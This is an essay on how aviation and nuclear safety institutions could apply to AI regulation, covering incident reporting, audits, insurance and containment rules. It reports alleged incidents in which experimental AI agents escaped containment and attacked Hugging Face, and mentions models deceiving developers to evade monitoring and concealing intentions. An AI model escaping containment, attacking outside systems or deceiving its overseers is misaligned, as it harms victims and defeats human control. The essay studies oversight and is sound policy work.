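Aviation and nuclear power would keep most of their safety rules if they lost their numeric risk levels. Pilots would still report near misses, and airlines would still need a regulator's approval before carrying passengers in a new type of aircraft. Neither practice requires knowing how often accidents happen, so AI regulators could in principle copy both now. But these institutions depend on other conditions, and AI meets some of them far better than others.

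### Reporting near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA then set up a reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Anyone who works in aviation can report a mistake to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the report. If the mistake was unintentional and the person reports it within ten days, the FAA usually imposes no penalty.

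Airlines also pool their data. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes a group of airlines, unions and government bodies that formed in 1997 and agreed that airlines would not compete on safety. Analysts now study recordings from ordinary flights and can see, for example, that approaches to a certain runway are becoming too fast. Higgins proposes a similar group for AI, and a button on every AI product that would send a user's report to both the group and the company.

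A reporting system like this needs near misses that people can recognise and a recipient who won't punish them for reporting. AI has plenty of near misses. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. California sued OpenAI in November. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the state's allegation, which no court has tested, that the company's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times.

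California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers few of these events. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the model), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without casualties, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

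California said that OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). US nuclear regulators, by contrast, study any fault that had a one-in-a-million chance of damaging a reactor core. The following month, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations, including wider incident reporting, but the legislature has not yet acted on them.

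The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice adds deadlines for developers that have signed it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. For deaths and other serious harms, they have ten or fifteen days. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

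Protection for the people who report is patchier. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects, mainly to staff whose job is to manage the most serious risks. In aviation, by contrast, a mechanic or a flight attendant can report to NASA. Rich Barton-Cooper argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that outside researchers who find a dangerous flaw in a model have nowhere safe to report it. As one remedy, Allen (2026) proposes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the US standards agency NIST run an incident database modelled on aviation's.

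Even a complete set of reports would do little good if only one state office saw it. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from January 2027 California's emergency services office will publish only anonymised totals and summaries. A rival developer might then learn that another company's test environment had failed but not how, much as TWA never learned what United knew. Competition makes fuller sharing harder. Airlines could agree not to compete on safety partly because a crash frightens passengers away from all of them, but some AI companies advertise themselves as safer than their rivals.

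### Investigating accidents

Under ICAO's rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board runs these investigations. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. By law, its accident reports cannot be used in lawsuits for damages, so manufacturers and pilots have less to lose by explaining what they did.

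The people investigating AI incidents are mostly law enforcers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October, a day after reports of a likely federal investigation into several developers. The attorney general's November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face over about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of an escape for weeks, and notes OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

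A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, and the victims of an attack deserve redress. But an OpenAI engineer who now explains candidly what went wrong also supplies evidence against the company. Aviation separates safety investigations from lawsuits so that neither interferes with the other, and no country has a body that does this for AI. The closest American precedent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began studying major hacking incidents in 2022 but could not compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

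AISI's reconstruction of the attack that Mythos 5 attempted in July comes closest to an air accident report. However, AISI was investigating an attack that happened during its own test, so it lacked the independence of an air accident investigator.

People who investigate AI accidents could have much better evidence than aviation investigators. With the same model and the same starting conditions, they can rerun the events many times and change one detail at a time, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft. To make this possible, developers must keep the exact version of the model and complete logs of its actions, the equivalent of a flight recorder. They must also show outsiders commercially sensitive material. Lawmakers could require developers to preserve this evidence without first estimating the probability of an accident.

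### Approval before use

An aircraft manufacturer has to show the regulator that a new design meets the rules, and if the evidence is unclear, the aircraft cannot enter service. This puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which knows most about the product and profits from it. It works when both sides agree on what counts as evidence and use begins at a definite moment.

Capability tests and risk models are the best evidence available on AI risk, but their weaknesses make it hard to say what a developer would have to show a regulator. Developers also use models internally before releasing them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI, so a regulator who examined models only at launch would have been too late. SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California's November recommendations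 go further and call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

No American regulator can currently withhold approval of an AI model. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a presidential order from June that invites companies to give security agencies early access to their models but gives the agencies no power to block a launch. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the EU, developers decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, although the European Commission can later order a model off the market. China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch since 2023, but the assessment concentrates on what they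 say about politics and other sensitive subjects.

Waiting for approval takes up a larger share of an AI model's commercial life than of an airliner's. Manufacturers sell an airliner for decades, so they can tolerate a year of certification. If a model leads its field for only four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of that lead, and a competitor in a country without reviews loses no time. An approval rule that covered every leading developer would remove much of this disadvantage.

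### Fixed design rules

Aviation rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. Engineers assume that a part has broken and check what happens next. Nuclear regulators use a similar rule for a reactor's safety systems. These rules are "deterministic", meaning that a design either satisfies them or doesn't, and an inspector can often tell which from drawings and tests.

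Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed rules of this kind with estimates of probability. The fixed rules guard against outcomes that society refuses to accept, while the estimates cover the wider range of risks. They want AI to have both, but argue that fixed rules are difficult with current models. An engineer can trace every hydraulic line in an aircraft because somebody designed it, but nobody has a plan of an AI model, because training produces it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safe behaviour developers could prove.

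The difficulty is much smaller for rules about what surrounds a model than for rules about what the model will do, such as "this model will never deceive its operator". A regulator could require that no single failure give a test agent access to the internet. Engineers would then have to assume that the first barrier had failed and show that a second one held. An inspector could check this by deliberately opening the first barrier. Similar rules could require two people to approve the removal of a model's safeguards, or require a way to stop every running copy without relying on the model's cooperation.

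Two barriers give less protection against AI agents than against a broken pump, because hundreds of agents that have broken through the first barrier may spend days looking for a gap in the second. The second barrier gives people time to notice that the first has failed, but this helps only if someone is watching. California alleges that OpenAI's isolation and monitoring were both inadequate. If so, both safeguards failed because the company had paid too little attention to containment.

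No law yet contains such a rule for AI. California's recommendations include shutdown procedures verified by outsiders and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This could work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but once a company has published a model's weights, other people can keep their copies running despite a shutdown order. A company that adopts fixed rules voluntarily also bears the expense and delay alone, and a rival in a hurry has an obvious reason to forgo slower, better-isolated tests.

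### Controlling changes

Modifying a safe design can make it unsafe, so aviation and nuclear regulators control changes as well as new products. American aircraft rules treat a change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength and reliability, and the FAA must approve major changes. A nuclear plant operator may alter equipment without permission unless the change would, among other things, more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or create a new kind of accident. These controls depend on someone classifying the change correctly, as the 737 MAX shows.

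Changes are easier to detect in an AI model than in an aircraft. Two aircraft of the same type differ slightly in manufacture and wear, but copies of a model's weights are identical, and a short calculation can show whether anyone has altered even one number. A hospital could insist on the exact version it had tested. The effects of a change are harder to predict. An engineer who replaces a pump knows roughly which other systems it can affect, but further training can alter every part of a model at once, and a skill learned in one area may appear in another.

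SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, and makes large developers explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. The developer classifies its own changes, as Boeing largely did. A stricter rule could require a fixed set of tests after any further training, however minor the developer considers it. Companies that update their products every few weeks would resist this, because each round of tests would delay improvements customers were waiting for.

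### Justification and reduction below the limit

Radiation protection applies two further principles to doses below the limit. Justification requires that an exposure do more good than harm, which lets a government rule out a whole class of activities. Many countries ban adding radioactive material to toys and jewellery on this ground, however small the dose. Optimisation is the duty to reduce doses as far as is reasonable, and US regulators now propose to drop it.

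Optimisation requires a way to compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit. In its cost-benefit analyses, the NRC values avoiding 10 millisieverts of dose, summed over everyone exposed, at about $5,200. On that basis, a shield that reduces the dose to each of 20 workers by 5 millisieverts would be worth up to about $52,000.

AI has no such exchange rate, but a developer can still compare safeguards. If one monitor misses 10 percent of planted attacks and another misses 5 percent, the second halves the risk from missed attacks, whatever the total risk is. A duty to reduce risk would require the developer to adopt the better monitor or explain why the expense or delay was unreasonable. This requirement is weak because a developer in a close race can call almost any delay unreasonable. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mitigate the largest risks, but they don't have to keep reducing a risk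 once it is acceptable by their own criteria.

Justification is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, since the same model may help someone develop a vaccine or commit fraud. A regulator could apply it more easily to particular practices. California says in its complaint that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments, and a regulator could ask what OpenAI learns from this that it couldn't learn more safely. California also recommends a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Such a cap would be a judgment about justification, made by the state instead of the company. It would also be the first rule that a competing country had reason to avoid, because automated research could give it a lead over others.

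### Outside audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors should check AI developers' safety claims, as they check companies' accounts for investors. The auditors should examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making, because harm can occur even if a model never goes on sale. They would see confidential material, such as training records and the model's internals, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

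The January 2026 paper sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. It recommends that the leading developers move to level 2 soon, where auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now even a thorough auditor has to take some of a developer's statements on trust.

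Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. This would tie auditing to change control, because a developer that altered a model would lose its clean report until auditors reviewed it again.

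Auditors must be willing to displease the company that pays them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and slightly more for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Congress then created a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, limits on moving between audit firms and developers, and rules to stop developers from choosing auditors for their leniency. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers should instead be required to buy liability insurance, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

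At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each would hire an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to read the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026).

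California has gone beyond voluntary promises with two laws, one creating a state register of AI auditors and the other setting up a framework for independent verification organisations. A California Assembly analysis describes a commission that would write standards for these organisations and set procedures for suspending auditors. Developers do not yet have to use them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes California's SB 53 as a first step that generates evidence for later policy, and recommends that the state strengthen its capacity to check what companies tell it.

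### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but AI catastrophe has no past losses to use. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, point out that the US government faced the same problem with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. It agreed to share extreme losses with insurers, and since 2016 the Treasury has asked them each year to estimate the cost of a hypothetical attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. Insurers receive the exact crash location and an assumed length for the cloud outage.

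Most relevant insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. They argue that even if the estimates were rough, writing a detailed scenario would lead people to think of countermeasures, and the insurers' discipline would filter out the least plausible scenarios.

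An exercise of this kind would estimate the damage from an AI disaster but not its probability. Insurers calculate the damage if the attack happens, and the Treasury does not need them to agree on how likely it is. A regulator setting a numeric limit on AI risk would still have to find the probability elsewhere. The damage estimates would nevertheless help the regulator decide which disasters deserve the strictest design rules and how large a loss a developer must be able to pay for.

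The method also has an upper limit. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants causes more than $240 billion in losses, but the terrorism programme covers losses only up to $100 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster could be far larger, with one failure setting off others around the world. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that many businesses depend on a few models, so one fault could lead all of them to file claims at once. The paper still describes coverage in the billions as achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in October that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

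AI developers could insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and review its members' incidents. American nuclear operators have insured one another's plants this way for decades. Each member would have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, which few other arrangements provide. However, a company that considered itself safer than the rest might refuse to join.

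### Revising the standards

The ICRP has replaced its main recommendations about every 15 years, most recently in 1990 and 2007, and many nuclear plants undergo a full safety review every ten years. A fixed schedule forces people to reconsider a standard even when no accident has drawn attention to it. This approach works if new evidence arrives before the old standard becomes useless.

AI shortens that time to months. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Developers can still weaken their frameworks, but if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A state department must also recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model.

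SB 53's definition of a frontier developer already needs attention. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found in January 2026 that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have used enough training compute to meet it, and that only OpenAI also had enough revenue to face the law's strictest duties. Anthropic and Google were not on that list, although their models are among the most capable. The state may know more than the public does. A yearly revision of the definition could bring in developers whose efficient training keeps them below the compute threshold, unless they persuade lawmakers to keep the old one.

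### Review between states

Aircraft cross borders, so each country depends on the others' regulators. ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. The FAA also makes its own assessments and can stop a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States if that country's regulator falls short. Under a 1994 nuclear safety convention, each member government reports on its plants every three years and answers questions from the others, but faces no penalty for poor performance.

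Both arrangements assume that each state has a regulator to review and some reason to cooperate. Governments' AI institutes have tested models together since 2024, but they don't inspect one another's rules, and few countries have binding rules to inspect. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The signers set no deadlines or common risk limits.

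Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That schedule looks ambitious given how long nuclear agreements took. After Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents in five months, but took eight years to agree to review one another's safety. Guterres is asking for more than a warning system, and there has been no comparable AI disaster to persuade reluctant states.

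Rivalry between governments is also a bigger obstacle to inspecting AI than to inspecting reactors. A government that lets foreign inspectors into a reactor gives away little of military value, whereas an AI model that writes software for a bank may also find weaknesses in another country's defences. Felix Choussat argues in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could give joint teams of auditors broad access to the major AI companies, without waiting for new technology to verify an agreement. That would answer the technical objection, but each government would still have to decide whether the danger from the other's AI outweighed the risk of admitting its inspectors.

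### How AI compares

| Institution | What it relies on | How far AI meets this | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reporting | Recognisable near misses and protection for those who report | Many near misses, little protection | Duties in the EU and three US states, with a high threshold in California |
| Accident investigation | Good evidence and separation from blame | Potentially excellent evidence, no separation | Lawsuits, subpoenas and internal reviews |
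| Approval before use | Agreed evidence and a clear start of use | Poorly | Voluntary US previews, self-assessment in the EU, registration in China |
| Fixed design rules | Parts that inspectors can check | Well around a model, badly inside it | Recommendations in California |
| Control of changes | Predictable effects | Changes are easy to detect but hard to predict | Reports on substantially modified models |
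| Justification and reduction | Comparison of harms, benefits and costs | Partly, for particular practices and safeguards | An EU duty to mitigate the largest risks |
| Outside audit | Access, standards and independence | Partly | A voluntary US accord and new California laws on auditors |
| Priced scenarios | Losses that insurers can estimate | For smaller disasters | A proposal |
| Scheduled revision | Evidence that arrives in time | Barely | Yearly reviews in California |
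| Review between states | National regulators and a reason to cooperate | Poorly | The Paris Call and the UN proposal |

### Whether the institutions need accidents anyway

A sceptic can reply that these institutions worked only because accidents kept correcting them. Near-miss reporting began after a crash killed 92 people, and nuclear operators started inspecting one another's plants worldwide after Chernobyl. Higgins counts about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation since 1908, and investigators learned from many of them. Downer argues that airliners are safe because of this accumulated experience, and that the formal rules get too much of the credit. If so, AI regulators who copied the rules without the experience would get little of the safety.

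The sceptic is right about the content of many rules, because rules written without experience can guard against the wrong thing. Before Three Mile Island, for example, regulators focused too much on huge pipe breaks.

The reactor at Three Mile Island stood inside a thick concrete containment building. Regulators had required such buildings before any American power reactor had melted down, because they assumed the fuel might someday escape its other barriers. They hadn't foreseen how the accident would unfold, but the building still kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable building. A design rule like this can work the first time it is needed, because it limits the damage from failures nobody predicted.

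Correcting a safeguard later also takes much less evidence than establishing a numeric risk level, because a single escape can show that a barrier has a flaw. AI developers already have cases to learn from, if they report them and let outsiders investigate. Studying incidents does not help with hidden failures, since a model that conceals its intentions produces no incident to study. For those, regulators have to rely on rules that assume the model may be untrustworthy, such as requiring isolation that works even if the model misbehaves.

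A containment building protects people because the reactor stays inside it. AI companies earn money by releasing models to write software, send messages and operate other people's computers. Strict isolation is therefore most practical during training and testing, which is also when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A rule requiring a second barrier would have applied to that test from the start, even if no model had escaped before.
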